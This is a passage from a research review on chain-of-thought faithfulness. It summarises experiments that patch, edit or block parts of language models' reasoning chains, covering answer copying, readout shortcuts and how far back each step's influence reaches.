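The evidence is clearest for B, because it can be calculated from a single equation. For the final answer, the measure can miss a partial effect. Suppose a patch to the question made the model use the other problem's B, which is 6, but left the rest of A=2+B unchanged. The model would answer 8, which matches neither problem, and the patch would count as a failure. Kudo and colleagues therefore also recorded how often the output stayed the same.

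The result for B was strongest in the general Qwen models. In the Yi, Llama and Mistral models, B=5 also depended weakly on the question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was another exception to the Qwen pattern. It is the only one of the nine models with further training on mathematics, so its result is a reason to test fine-tuned models separately, but it can't show that the training caused the difference.

### Is the chain faithful?

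Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chain is faithful, at least in their controlled setting. Their experiment supports this for the calculation because, given a written chain, Qwen2.5-7B computes each result from the latest written equation, and the answer follows from those results. This step-following matches Xin's finding that capable models follow edits when each step records the current state.

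But the forced chain had already restated "B=2+3" before the model had to calculate B, so the model had no need to go back to the question for either number. The experiment is like editing the question in the pen problem after the model has written "12×8=", which can't show where the model got the 12 and the 8.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Kudo and colleagues patched the last digit in the question. The answer changed in 100% of cases when they let the model write its own chain, but in none when they forced it to keep the original chain. So the question can determine the answer entirely through the chain, even though it has no direct effect once the chain is fixed.

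In the 2026 version, Kudo and colleagues exclude the link from the question to the chain, arguing that users see the chain and the answer together and mainly need to know whether one explains the other. This limit is reasonable for a study of faithfulness, but it means the results don't show how a model chooses its next step or finds a premise it has not used yet. The shorter chain "B=5, A=6" would allow a better test, since the model has to take the 2 and the 3 from the question, and patching them there should change B.

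Cox (2025), in *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, tested the link that Kudo and colleagues left out. Cox altered an answer the model had apparently computed before its chain and measured how often the final answer changed. The model then wrote its chain freely, so the alteration could have changed the final answer directly or by changing the chain. Kudo and colleagues point out that Cox's probes could detect the answer early in general-knowledge tasks, such as sports questions, but were less successful on a logical deduction task. Task simplicity may therefore matter more than whether the model writes a chain.

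### Planning the steps from the question

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied how a model uses the question before it writes anything. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on artificial word problems about, for example, the number of backpacks in each classroom of a school. The sentences in each problem came in random order, and many described quantities that the solution did not need. All arithmetic was modulo 23.

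In a simplified example, X = 3+2, E = 3+X and Y = X+2, and the task is to find Y. The shortest solution computes X and then Y, skipping E. The training solutions contained only necessary steps. After training, the model solved 99% of new problems like those it had trained on, and its correct solutions almost never included an unnecessary step. Some test problems needed 23 operations, although the model had trained on problems with at most 15.

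To write such solutions, the model has to identify which quantities it needs. Ye, Xu and colleagues cut off the text after the question, added the description of one quantity between two markers, and trained a probe to predict whether the solution would need that quantity. Since the added text changed the input, they also trained a small adjustment to the model's input layer. They ran the same procedure on an untrained model to check that the probe and the adjustment weren't solving the task by themselves.

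Before the model wrote its first step, the probe was right 99.8% of the time on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% on problems with 23. Other probes could identify which quantities depended on which, including ones the solution did not need.

The probes also predicted some mistakes. When Ye, Xu and colleagues replaced the question at the end of a problem with a different one, the model sometimes calculated quantities it did not need. For more than half of these, the probe had marked the quantity as necessary before the first step. This suggests that the model uses the plan that the probe reads, but the evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not patch the plan to see whether the steps would change.

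A plan of this kind is compatible with step-following. In the pen problem, a model could determine from the question that it needs a multiplication, a subtraction and a division, and still take the 96 from its first step. The GPT-2 experiment doesn't show whether the model also computed the values in advance. Its probe for values learned to output "not yet known" for any quantity the solution had not reached, so it could not have detected a value the model had computed early.

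The planning may also depend on training. This GPT-2 was trained only on such problems, each with the shortest possible solution. The models that Aoki and colleagues prompted but did not train seemed to plan just a few steps ahead. A fine-tuned model could resemble either, depending on how much planning ahead helps it produce solutions like those in its training data.

### When the edit changes the mechanism

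Edits and patches both assume that the model works the same way during the experiment as it does normally. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, challenge this assumption. At Brown University, they studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which they prompted to add three-digit numbers step by step. They put its reasoning into a fixed format and made 256 versions with different numbers. For 111+435, the chain splits 435 into hundreds, tens and units and adds them one at a time:

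111+400 = 511, 511+30 = 541, 541+5 = 546.

They then changed the second 511 to 611, so that the next calculation began "611+30". A model that follows this step would write 641. GPT-OSS-20B wrote the result implied by the edit in only 21.1% of cases, which on its own suggests that it mostly ignores the step.

Kang and colleagues suspected that the model was detecting the inconsistency and avoiding the edited number. They recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, from 20 unedited problems. They then imposed these patterns on the edited runs, so that the model had to draw on the edited number as it would on a normal one. The model followed the edit in 73.3% of cases. The rate was 14.7% when they imposed patterns from 20 edited problems, so the rise did not come merely from using another problem's attention.

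Patching one layer at a time produced a similar pattern. The model mostly used the changed number when Kang and colleagues inserted it in layers 5 to 19, and mostly kept the original result when they inserted it earlier or later. They suggest that the early layers check the number for consistency, the middle layers use it, and the result is already fixed by the late layers.

If they are right, an ordinary text edit understates how much the model relies on unedited steps. The evidence is strongest for this step. Imposing normal attention generally made the model follow edits more often at other steps too. One exception was the step that restates the sum, where both kinds of imposed attention made the model follow edits less often. Kang and colleagues think the procedure may have damaged the model's processing there.

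A further test suggests a simple cause. The number 511 appears twice in the chain, first as a result and then at the start of the next calculation. The table shows how often the model followed an edit to each copy.

| Edited number | Followed the edit |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

When the two copies agreed, the model followed them every time, even though "111+400=611" is wrong and the question gives the right numbers. This is strong evidence of step-following and fits the voting account of GPT-4's recoveries. When the copies disagreed, the model usually wrote the original result. Kang and colleagues think it often worked that result out from the question, or backwards from a sum it had already computed.

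DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller reasoning model, followed edits to its steps far more often. The paper attributes this to the model's extensive training on mathematics, although the model also wrote its chains in a different format.

The objection could help explain why Kudo and colleagues' patches to the question failed, but not why their patches to the chain worked. When they patched the question, an intact copy of "B=2+3" remained in the chain, closer to the result. Their patches to the chain also conflicted with the question, but the model followed them anyway, and a tendency to avoid inconsistent numbers would have made those patches less successful. The same concern applies to experiments that block attention to earlier steps, since the model may then use a source that it otherwise wouldn't.

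Patches can also make an unimportant state appear to matter. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened because a patch activated a pathway that the model did not normally use. Kudo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states carry mixed information and that their patches may have introduced noise. Comparing the states where patches succeed with the states the model attends to in unedited runs would help show whether the model normally uses the patched pathway.

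## Copying the last number instead of using the reasoning

After a model finishes its chain, it still has to turn the chain into a final answer, a stage called the answer readout. In the pen problem, the chain ends with 76÷4=19, so the model could divide 76 by 4 again or just copy the 19. Copying is sensible because the last number in a finished chain is normally the answer. Even if the model copies the 19, the chain can still be faithful, provided the model calculated that number from its earlier steps. The two methods give different answers only when the last number conflicts with the steps before it, so researchers test for copying by creating that conflict.

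### One chain in seven versions

In *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), Ming Liu tested three small instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. For each model, Liu kept only the problems it could solve from a set of 500 GSM8K problems (335 for Qwen, 228 for Llama and 331 for Gemma). Liu then gave the model a chain of thought as a forced prefix, followed by the marker that precedes the answer in GSM8K solutions, and the model had to answer immediately.

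The table shows the edits applied to the pen problem and the share of correct answers for each version. Altered numbers are roughly 30% higher or lower than the originals.

| Chain the model reads | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact: 12×8=96, 96−20=76, 76÷4=19 | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Only the answer preserved: 15×6=68, 68−26=98, 98÷3=19 | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| All numbers altered: 15×6=68, 68−26=98, 98÷3=24 | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
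| Only the answer altered: 12×8=96, 96−20=76, 76÷4=24 | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Cut before the answer: 12×8=96, 96−20=76 | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Cut, with a closing sentence that contains no number | 46.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
| No chain | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Liu divides the accuracy on intact chains into three parts:

accuracy with an intact chain = accuracy with all numbers altered + gain from restoring the answer + gain from restoring the other numbers.

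For Qwen, the split is 100 = 7.9 + 92.1 + 0. Restoring the correct answer recovered almost all of the accuracy (92.1), and restoring the steps added nothing. This is weak evidence of copying, because a model that follows the steps would also fail when every number is wrong, and it would have nothing left to calculate once the correct answer is in the chain.

Qwen was right 39.9% of the time when the chain stopped before the answer, but only 7.6% of the time when the same correct steps were followed by a wrong answer. The steps helped, since its accuracy with no chain was only 10.6%. Qwen could often finish the calculation from them, but it rarely did so when the chain already included a result.

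However, the wrong number in this test comes from a written calculation, 76÷4=24. A model that used this step would also answer 24, so the test can't distinguish copying the last number from using the reasoning.

Liu says the cut chain has no number at the end, but in the pen problem it ends with 76. A model that always copied the last number would answer 76, so Qwen must sometimes have done something else. To reach 19, it would also need the 4, which appears only in the question. This condition therefore tests whether the model uses the question as well as the steps.

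To see how much calculation the models were doing, Liu checked whether a single operation on two numbers in the last remaining sentence would give the answer. Qwen was right on 45.1% of the problems where it would and 22.5% of the rest. The 22.5% doesn't cleanly measure accuracy on longer calculations, because that group would include the pen problem, which needs only one more division but whose 4 is not in the last sentence.

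Gemma's results are the least reliable. It answered 60.4% of problems correctly when given an intact chain, although it had solved all of them by itself. Liu attributes this to a mismatch between the prefix format and Gemma's chat format, but an appendix gives 99.7% for what should be the same condition.

### Which numbers the models copy

A stronger test leaves the whole correct chain in place and adds a wrong answer after it. For example, "Therefore, the answer is 20" follows a sentence that gives the correct answer, 19. When the added number was off by one, Qwen copied it 94.9% of the time and Llama 94.7%. When it was a random number with the same number of digits, the rates were 88.1% and 87.2%.

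On 196 problems that Gemma could answer from the unaltered chain, it copied an added wrong number in only 12 to 19% of cases. But when the wrong number replaced the correct one, Gemma copied it 57.4% of the time, close to the 60% of intact chains from which it read the answer correctly. Gemma apparently tends to give the correct answer when the chain contains both numbers, but does little to work it out when the chain contains only the wrong one.

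The wording around the number matters too:

| Text added after the correct chain | Qwen copies X | Llama copies X |
|---|---|---|
| "the answer is X" | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| "But wait, actually it should be X" | 77.0% | 84.6% |
| X alone | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| "Note: X" | 20.6% | 33.9% |

Position alone can't explain these differences, because X is always the last number. The models mostly copy a number that the text presents as the answer, so their behaviour seems less mechanical than "copying the last number" implies. A model that answers 20 after "actually it should be 20" may be using the text as a correction, and the test can't distinguish that from copying.

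Llama also copied the added number less often than Qwen when that number had already appeared as an intermediate result (25% of the time, compared with 86%). In the pen problem, an example would be adding "the answer is 76".

The answer's position still has its own effect on accuracy. In problems with at least five steps, Liu moved the step containing the answer to different places and shuffled the others. Qwen was right 61.4% of the time when that step came first, 68.5% when it came three quarters of the way through, and 99.2% when it came last. Llama's accuracy also jumped at the end, from 76.7% to 96.3%. If the models simply gave more weight to recent text, accuracy should have risen more evenly.

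Liu looked for the source of this behaviour in the models' attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Switching off the five heads that attended most to the answer lowered Llama's accuracy from 99% to 79%, while switching off five random heads had no effect. In Qwen, switching off the top five had no effect, and it took 17 heads to roughly halve the accuracy. So the two models may copy in similar ways without sharing a simple mechanism.

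The models also wrote their own chains in one test. Their final answers matched the last number in the chain 96 to 97% of the time, and at least 90% of the time even when the answer was wrong. The matches on wrong answers don't show that the models copied, because a faithful model's wrong answer can also match the last number. For example, if a model miscalculates 96−20 as 72 and continues with 72÷4=18, its chain ends with 18, and it would report 18 if it were faithful. Liu takes these matches as a sign of copying, arguing that a model that calculated its answers would sometimes make errors that match other numbers in the chain, but the model in this example calculates its answer and its error still matches the last number.

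### Larger models and earlier training

Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied far less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the added wrong number 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so between 4.5% and 31.7% of the time, depending on the kind of number. They still depended on the correct answer appearing somewhere. When all the numbers were altered, Qwen2.5-7B was right 1% of the time, and restoring only the answer raised this to 95%.

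The other numbers also affected the larger Llama's accuracy. Altering everything in the chain except the correct answer reduced its accuracy from 100% to about 80%. The same edit reduced the 1-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Liu calls the results at this size preliminary because they come from only two models.

The small Qwen base model copied an added wrong number 71.5% of the time before instruction tuning, so the tuning did not create this behavior. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on longer reasoning, copied at almost the same rate, 70.6%.

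Much larger models can find the answer when it is not at the end. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 32 to 671 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They shuffled the lines of each model's own chain and made it answer immediately. The accuracy of OLMo-3.1-32B stayed at 78%, and the other two models changed by at most one percentage point. Shuffling usually moves the answer away from the end, so these models must have identified it by something other than its position there.

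Chen and colleagues also inserted three sentences with false answers for every mention of the true one, and accuracy did not change. This is evidence that these models, at least, do not simply choose the most frequent number. But replacing every digit in the chain with a blank symbol reduced accuracy to zero, so the models needed the numbers even though they did not need the steps in order.

### Removing the answer line

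Copying can mislead researchers who damage parts of a chain to find out which steps matter. Gabriel Garcia shows how in *The Last Word Often Wins*, a study of ten open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The GSM8K chains in that study end with a line such as "The answer is 19," so damaging the end of a chain also damages an answer the model could copy.

Garcia divided each chain into thirds and damaged one third at a time by swapping operators and adding 1 to numbers, leaving the rest of the chain in place. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was right 97% of the time with intact chains, 98% with a damaged beginning, 97% with a damaged middle and 21% with a damaged end. From these results alone, only the last steps seem to matter.

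Garcia then removed the answer line and kept the reasoning. Damaging the end now lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, a drop of 4 percentage points instead of 76. Most of the apparent importance of the last steps came from the answer line.

The exact ratio is much less certain than the finding that most of the effect disappears. Garcia describes the comparison as matched on 300 problems, but the 76-point drop is the same as the one reported for a smaller set of 100. The 95% confidence interval for the 4-point drop is 0.8 to 7.2 points, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 11 to 95.

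The 92% is also surprising. Without the answer line, the last third of a chain should normally contain the final calculation, and a model that copied a damaged result from it would almost always be wrong. Either Qwen redid the calculation or the damage often left the correct result in the text.

Removing the answer line can cause other problems. When Garcia replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. With a more neutral sentence, its accuracy on undamaged chains was 27.3%, compared with 60.6% with the answer line. Garcia therefore compared the two formats on the 76 problems that the model solved in both. Damaging the end of the chain lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points with the answer line and by 11 without it.

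These results are a reason for caution about any study that damages one step and leaves the rest of the chain in place, because the model can still read the answer later in the chain. They are less of a problem for the experiments by Lanham and colleagues, Jia and Mu, and Xin, which removed everything after the edited step. Garcia presents the GSM8K experiment as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' method, but it kept the later steps, so it does not overturn their result.

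### Correct steps with a wrong answer line

Garcia also varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 300 problems in each condition.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Damaged steps | 95% | 2% |

The answer line has the larger effect. Garcia says that damaged reasoning lowers accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, but this is true only when the answer line is correct. When the line is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy from 2% to 40%, and from 4.7% to 35.3% in Qwen3-8B. So the steps do influence these models when the answer line contradicts them, but often not enough to produce the correct answer.

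The conflicting-answer test pairs correct steps with a wrong answer line. In the pen problem, the model would read the correct calculations followed by "The answer is 20." If it answers 20, it has copied the number from that line, whereas 19 means it has used the steps or solved the problem itself. As a control, each model also answers the question with no chain.

The table compares models on 100 problems each, using the same format.

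| Model | Correct | Followed the wrong line | Correct with no chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2% | 98% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 59% | 7% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 39% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93% | 6% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 1% | 30% |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models followed the wrong line much less often. This may be partly because they could solve more problems with no chain. But Qwen2.5-32B was right 94% of the time with a wrong line and only 30% with no chain, so it must have used the steps for most of its correct answers.

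The wording again made a large difference. With a stronger statement of the wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B got none of 200 problems right. Garcia reports that it followed the wrong line every time, but this includes answers with a stray minus sign. Without them, the rate is 30%.

Liu found that the same model copied an added wrong answer only 9.5% of the time. Both experiments put a wrong answer after correct reasoning but used different prompts. The large gap between their copying rates suggests that Liu's threshold of 7 billion parameters depends partly on the set-up. In both studies, larger models copied less often.

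They also agree that the copying starts before instruction tuning, but they disagree about how tuning affects it. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong line in 90% of cases, compared with 59% for the tuned version. In the small Qwen model that Liu tested, the tuned version copied more than the base version.

Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header before the question to test whether its presence alone would mislead Qwen2.5-7B. The model then followed it only 2% of the time and was right 94% of the time. As in Liu's experiment, the end of the chain had an especially strong influence on the answer.

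### Three checks for studies that edit chains

Garcia proposes three checks for studies that measure how much a chain matters by damaging it.

The first check is the question-only control. The model should do significantly better with the chain than without it, because otherwise its resistance to damaged steps is weak evidence of how it uses them. Qwen2.5-3B fails this check on Garcia's 60 harder artificial problems. It was right 18.3% of the time with the chain and 8.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so Garcia treats its results on those problems as descriptive only.

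The researcher should also describe the chain's format, especially where the answer appears, because this may affect which part of the chain the model relies on. In the artificial problems, the chains define the important quantities early and do not restate the answer at the end. Damaging the beginning of these chains reduced the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, from 80% to 3%, while damaging the end reduced it only to 70%. On GSM8K, only damage to the end clearly reduced the same model's accuracy.

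The third check is to edit the beginning, middle and end of the chain separately. Damaging only the end of GSM8K chains could suggest that the model depends heavily on its reasoning, and damaging only the middle could suggest the opposite.

These checks are easy to run and would catch a common error, but a study could pass all three and still measure copying. The decisive step is to remove the answer line and repeat the edits, which Garcia also recommends. None of the checks changes a number in the question, so they can't show whether a model that answers correctly despite a damaged step is using the question or the remaining steps.

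### Word order and altered results

The order of sentences in a chain can matter little to a model that reads it. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had one model write a chain and the same or another model answer from it, using models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. On difficult MATH problems, the answering model in one pairing was right 12.0% of the time with no chain and 70.7% with an intact one. Shuffling the sentences lowered accuracy only to 68.8%, while shuffling all the words lowered it to 33.3%.

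They then shuffled blocks of three words, keeping the order within each block, and accuracy was 57.8%. They measure the benefit of blocks of n words as the share of the gap between the two kinds of shuffling that the blocks recover:

GR(n) = [Acc(n) − Acc(shuffled words)] / [Acc(shuffled sentences) − Acc(shuffled words)].

Here GR(3) = (57.8 − 33.3) / (68.8 − 33.3), or 69%. On GSM8K and MATH, some model pairings needed five-word blocks to recover half the gap, perhaps because a calculation such as "96 − 20 = 76" takes several words.

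Wang and Wei also removed every sentence that stated the answer. This lowered accuracy by at most about half a percentage point on three multiple-choice datasets, in sharp contrast to Garcia's results. The difference may come from the task. The reader of a multiple-choice question only needs enough evidence to pick one of the listed answers, whereas the number that answers a GSM8K question may appear only in the chain.

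Reasoning models can also accept a wrong result when they have room to recalculate it. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, altered digits in the results of long calculations and gave the altered reasoning to models as their own earlier thinking. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 redid a multiplication and reached the correct last addition:

159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082.

The sum is 159,973,388,714,262, but the model wrote 159,973,389,714,262, the altered result already in its context. Its new steps were correct until then, and a reader who didn't redo the addition would probably miss the error.

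On word problems with one altered digit, DeepSeek-R1 adopted the wrong result every time it gave a final answer, while o3-mini never adopted it. In the long calculations, models generally detected the error more often when more digits were wrong. There were only six word problems, and DeepSeek-R1 gave no final answer on some of them, so the results are anecdotal evidence of how common the problem is. They do show that extra thinking doesn't always protect a model from a wrong result in its context.

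### Producing a chain and reading one

Most of these experiments test how a model reads the answer from a finished chain, not how it produces one. A model that copies the 19 at the end of the pen problem may have done all three calculations while writing the steps. Editing a chain the model wrote itself and then asking for an answer also tests reading. When Garcia had Qwen2.5-3B write its own chains and then changed the answer line, the model followed the wrong answer 69% of the time, about as often as with chains from the dataset (63%).

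To study how the same model produces answers, Garcia stopped it after each step it wrote and made it answer immediately. On 200 GSM8K problems, it was right 1.5% of the time before the first step, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the complete chain. Of the problems it eventually solved, it could already answer only 3.5% correctly after one step, compared with 4.1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

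Accuracy rises partly because some problems are short and may be finished after two or three steps. The test also misses answers that the model represents internally but can't yet write. Kudo and colleagues probed for such internal answers and found little sign of the final one before the model began its chain of thought, at least in the simple equations they studied.

This finding may not extend beyond arithmetic. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* reports that, on tasks such as judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible, removing the chain changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. In most of these cases, the model did not need its chain to reach its answer. But a model that has an answer before it writes anything can still abandon it after reading an incorrect chain. On a task about spotting anachronisms, where the chain helped accuracy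 least, an incorrect chain changed more than half of every model's answers.

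## How far back each step reaches, across training stages and in wrong solutions

The copying experiments mostly tested the answer readout. Earlier in the chain, each new step can draw on the question and every previous step. Dalton measured how quickly a step's influence fades with distance in three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning and after reinforcement learning (the final version). Dalton tested them on two-, four- and six-digit additions without further training.

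### Blocking one unit of the chain

Dalton used attention suppression, which Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed in *Thought Anchors*. The researcher gives the model a complete chain as forced text and picks one unit, which for Dalton was a heading, a bullet point or a sentence. The researcher then blocks all later tokens from attending to that unit at every layer, leaving the question and the rest of the chain visible. If the model was using the unit, its predictions for later units should change.

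For a blocked unit i and a later unit j, Dalton defines the effect as

D(i → j) = (1/|Tⱼ|) · Σₜ KL(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ),

where Tⱼ is the set of tokens in unit j, and Pₜ and Qₜ are the predictions for token t before and after the block.

Suppose the blocked unit in the pen problem is "12×8=96". The model's prediction of the 96 that opens the next step should become less certain, because the model would have to multiply again. Its predictions for "76÷4=19" should hardly change, since the 76 is still visible. So even in a model that reasons perfectly, blocking a unit should affect nearby steps strongly and more distant ones weakly.

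### The fall with distance

Dalton applied this to 202 chains for 101 problems with four or six digits. All three versions processed the same chains, which the supervised and final versions had generated, so the differences below come from how each version processes a chain, not from what it generates.

| Effect of blocking a unit | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
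|---|---|---|---|
| On the next unit, in nats | 0.751 | 1.315 | 1.424 |
| On units 11 or more away, in nats | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| Pairs 11 or more apart with an effect of at least 0.01 nats | 17.3% | 24.7% | 26.1% |

Dalton notes that earlier text has larger effects at long distances in the two later versions, but its influence reaches no further back in relative terms. In all three versions, the effect on the next unit is 65 to 69 times the effect at eleven or more units. The later stages roughly doubled both effects, and most of the increase came with preference tuning.

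Part of that increase could reflect the model's greater confidence. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens. The first token's raw score is 1 higher than the second's, and blocking a unit makes it 1 lower. The KL divergence is 0.46 nats. If training had doubled all the scores, the divergence would be 1.52 nats, although the model's preference would have flipped in the same way. Xin counted changed results instead and found that post-training by itself made little difference in models with 4 billion parameters or more.

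Blocking units near the end of the chain had the largest direct effect on the final answer. In the last fifth of the chain, the average effect on the answer's tokens was 0.286 nats in the supervised version and 0.489 in the final one, compared with at most 0.052 and 0.107 in the first four fifths. Ye and colleagues found that steps in the last part of a GSM8K chain contribute little. The two results may still be compatible, because Ye and colleagues measured the lead of the correct answer, while KL divergence reflects any change in the predictions. In Dalton's experiment, blocking a unit did not make the chain's own answer less probable on average, wherever the unit was.

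### Near or needed

The nearest text is also usually the text the model needs, because each column takes its carry from the column just before it. A model that follows the logic and one that just favours recent text would therefore show much the same fall with distance.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. It compares attention-suppression scores with a map of which steps build on which in the reasoning model QwQ-32B's solutions to competition problems. The scores predicted these links better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that always picks the closest steps.

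Bogdan and colleagues checked the attention-blocking method against a second method on 20 long chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. For the second method, they had the model rewrite a sentence and everything after it 100 times, and measured how much the later sentences changed. The two methods' scores had an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, given the noise and the fact that only the second method includes indirect effects. Still, it is modest support for reading any single score as a logical link. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking attention gives the model input unlike anything it saw in training.

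The method can detect distant links when a chain contains them. In one of their chains, the model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first proposes 20, later calculates 19, and in sentence 66 explains why 20 was wrong. Blocking sentence 12, where the model decided to recheck the 20, markedly affected sentence 66. Column addition rarely requires a model to go back that far, so Dalton's figures don't measure how far back the same model would reach on a problem that required it.

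Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) also found mostly local influence, using a different kind of intervention. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on written solutions to GSM8K-style problems. They altered the hidden state at the end of one step and measured how much this shifted the model's predicted answer at each later step. In all three models, the strongest effects were mainly from each step to the next. When the same base models reasoned in internal vectors instead of text, more of the influence skipped over steps. The local pattern therefore seems to depend partly on writing the steps down, not only on the problems. It also agrees with Kudo and colleagues' patching experiments, in which models took a value from the latest equation that stated it.

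### The question stays visible

Dalton blocked only units of the chain, not the question, so every distance is between two parts of the chain. The study has no direct measure of how much a step depends on the question.

Blocking units that repeat the problem, such as "What is 1367 + 5521?", had little effect in any version, but the model could still read the same information in the original question. Blocking units that pick out a digit from the question, such as "6 (from 221,651)", had a larger effect in the two later versions than in the supervised one. The models may copy what they need from the question into the chain and then work from the copy.

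Another of Dalton's experiments gives more evidence about how the models use the question, although it had a different purpose. With no chain, the supervised version correctly answered 99% of 100 additions with two or four digits, and the final version 98%. Dalton then supplied the first two thirds of a chain, added "Final answer:" and made the model answer. Accuracy fell to between 17% and 22%, depending on which version had written the chain and which was reading it. The full question was still in the prompt, and the models could almost always answer it without a chain, but the unfinished calculation usually prevented them from doing so.

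On four- and six-digit problems, accuracy likewise fell after the first few units and recovered only near the end. Dalton warns that an interrupted chain may just pull the model's output towards partial results, such as the sum of one column, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the answer. Such a pull would show that recent text can outweigh a question the model is able to answer, at least when the experimenter forces an answer mid-calculation. Garcia's similar test on word problems couldn't show this, because that model could rarely answer without a chain.

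### Exchanging chains between versions

Dalton also gave each version chains written by another version, cut off just before the final answer. The table shows accuracy on the same 100 additions.

| Version that answers | No chain | Chain from the supervised version | Chain from the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| Final | 98% | 91% | 95% |

Which version wrote the chain mattered more than which version read it. Both versions did better with chains from the final version, and Dalton found no reliable sign that either was better at using them. A separate comparison on 77 problems, which included the preference-tuned version, showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning apparently improved the chains this model writes more than its ability to read them.

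Every chain in the table lowered accuracy, because the models could already do these sums and some of the chains were wrong. For ten problems that both versions could solve without a chain, the supervised version had written a chain with a wrong answer. When given that chain, the supervised version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final version seven times. This is clear evidence that a chain can override the answer a model would give from the question. It doesn't show whether the models followed the steps or copied the answer, since a finished addition will often already contain the wrong total. The difference of three problems is too small to show that later training made the model more resistant to wrong chains.

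### Carries

Dalton scored each unit's importance by its largest effect on any later unit or on the answer. Units that use a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", scored higher in the preference-tuned and final versions than in the supervised one. Formatting scored low in all three versions.

A high score on a fixed chain might not matter when the model writes its own. To test this, Dalton let each version continue from the same partial chain, written by the final version, with the block still in place. Blocking the unit that uses a carry did little more damage than blocking a random unit. Dalton suspected that the model was recovering the carry from the previous unit, which typically contains something like "write 2, carry 1", so Dalton blocked both units. The table shows how often the complete answer was then correct.

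| Version | No block | Random pair of units blocked | Both carry units blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| Preference-tuned | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Final | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

Blocking both units was much more harmful, which matches what Kang and colleagues saw when they edited both copies of a number instead of one.

The comparison between versions is less certain. Dalton lists 51 problems for this test, but every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/28, so each is probably based on 28 problems. On the main measure, whether the digit in the affected column changed, the carry units did significantly more damage than a random pair only in the final version. But in the table, the supervised version loses more relative to the random pair (32 percentage points) than the final version does (25), so its lower importance scores evidently don't mean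 that it can work without its carries.

The block also disturbed digits in other columns and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the missing carry can't explain all the damage. Dalton tried to change the carry more precisely by altering internal activations, but in 64 test problems a direct patch never produced the answer that the opposite carry would give. On subtraction, the versions differed less in how much they relied on borrows.

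### More sensitive but no more accurate

Most of the increase in sensitivity to the written steps came during preference tuning, but the preference-tuned version did not gain the most over the supervised one. Relying more on the steps therefore does not seem to be enough to improve reasoning. The table compares each version's accuracy with and without a chain, counting only problems where both responses finished.

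| Version | Answer only | With a chain | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 79.1% | 84.1% | +5.0 (0.0 to 9.9) |
| Preference-tuned | 83.3% | 80.8% | −2.6 (−8.0 to 2.6) |
| Final | 86.9% | 93.1% | +6.2 (1.7 to 10.7) |

The rows cover different problems. The supervised version finished nearly all its six-digit responses, but the final version finished both responses on only 63 of 128 problems. This makes the final version's accuracy look better than it was. On 290 problems that both versions finished, the chain added 2.4 points for the supervised version and 6.2 for the final one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

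Preference tuning made the models more sensitive to their chain of thought, which helps when the steps are correct and hurts when they are wrong. Dalton can't identify what in the preference stage caused the increase, because each stage changed the training data as well as the objective. The results also come from only one model family.

### Attention in wrong solutions

Dalton's distances are averages over whole sets of chains. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked whether the pattern differs between right and wrong solutions to the same problem. They studied open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, without fine-tuning them. They call the response that follows the thinking the "summary".

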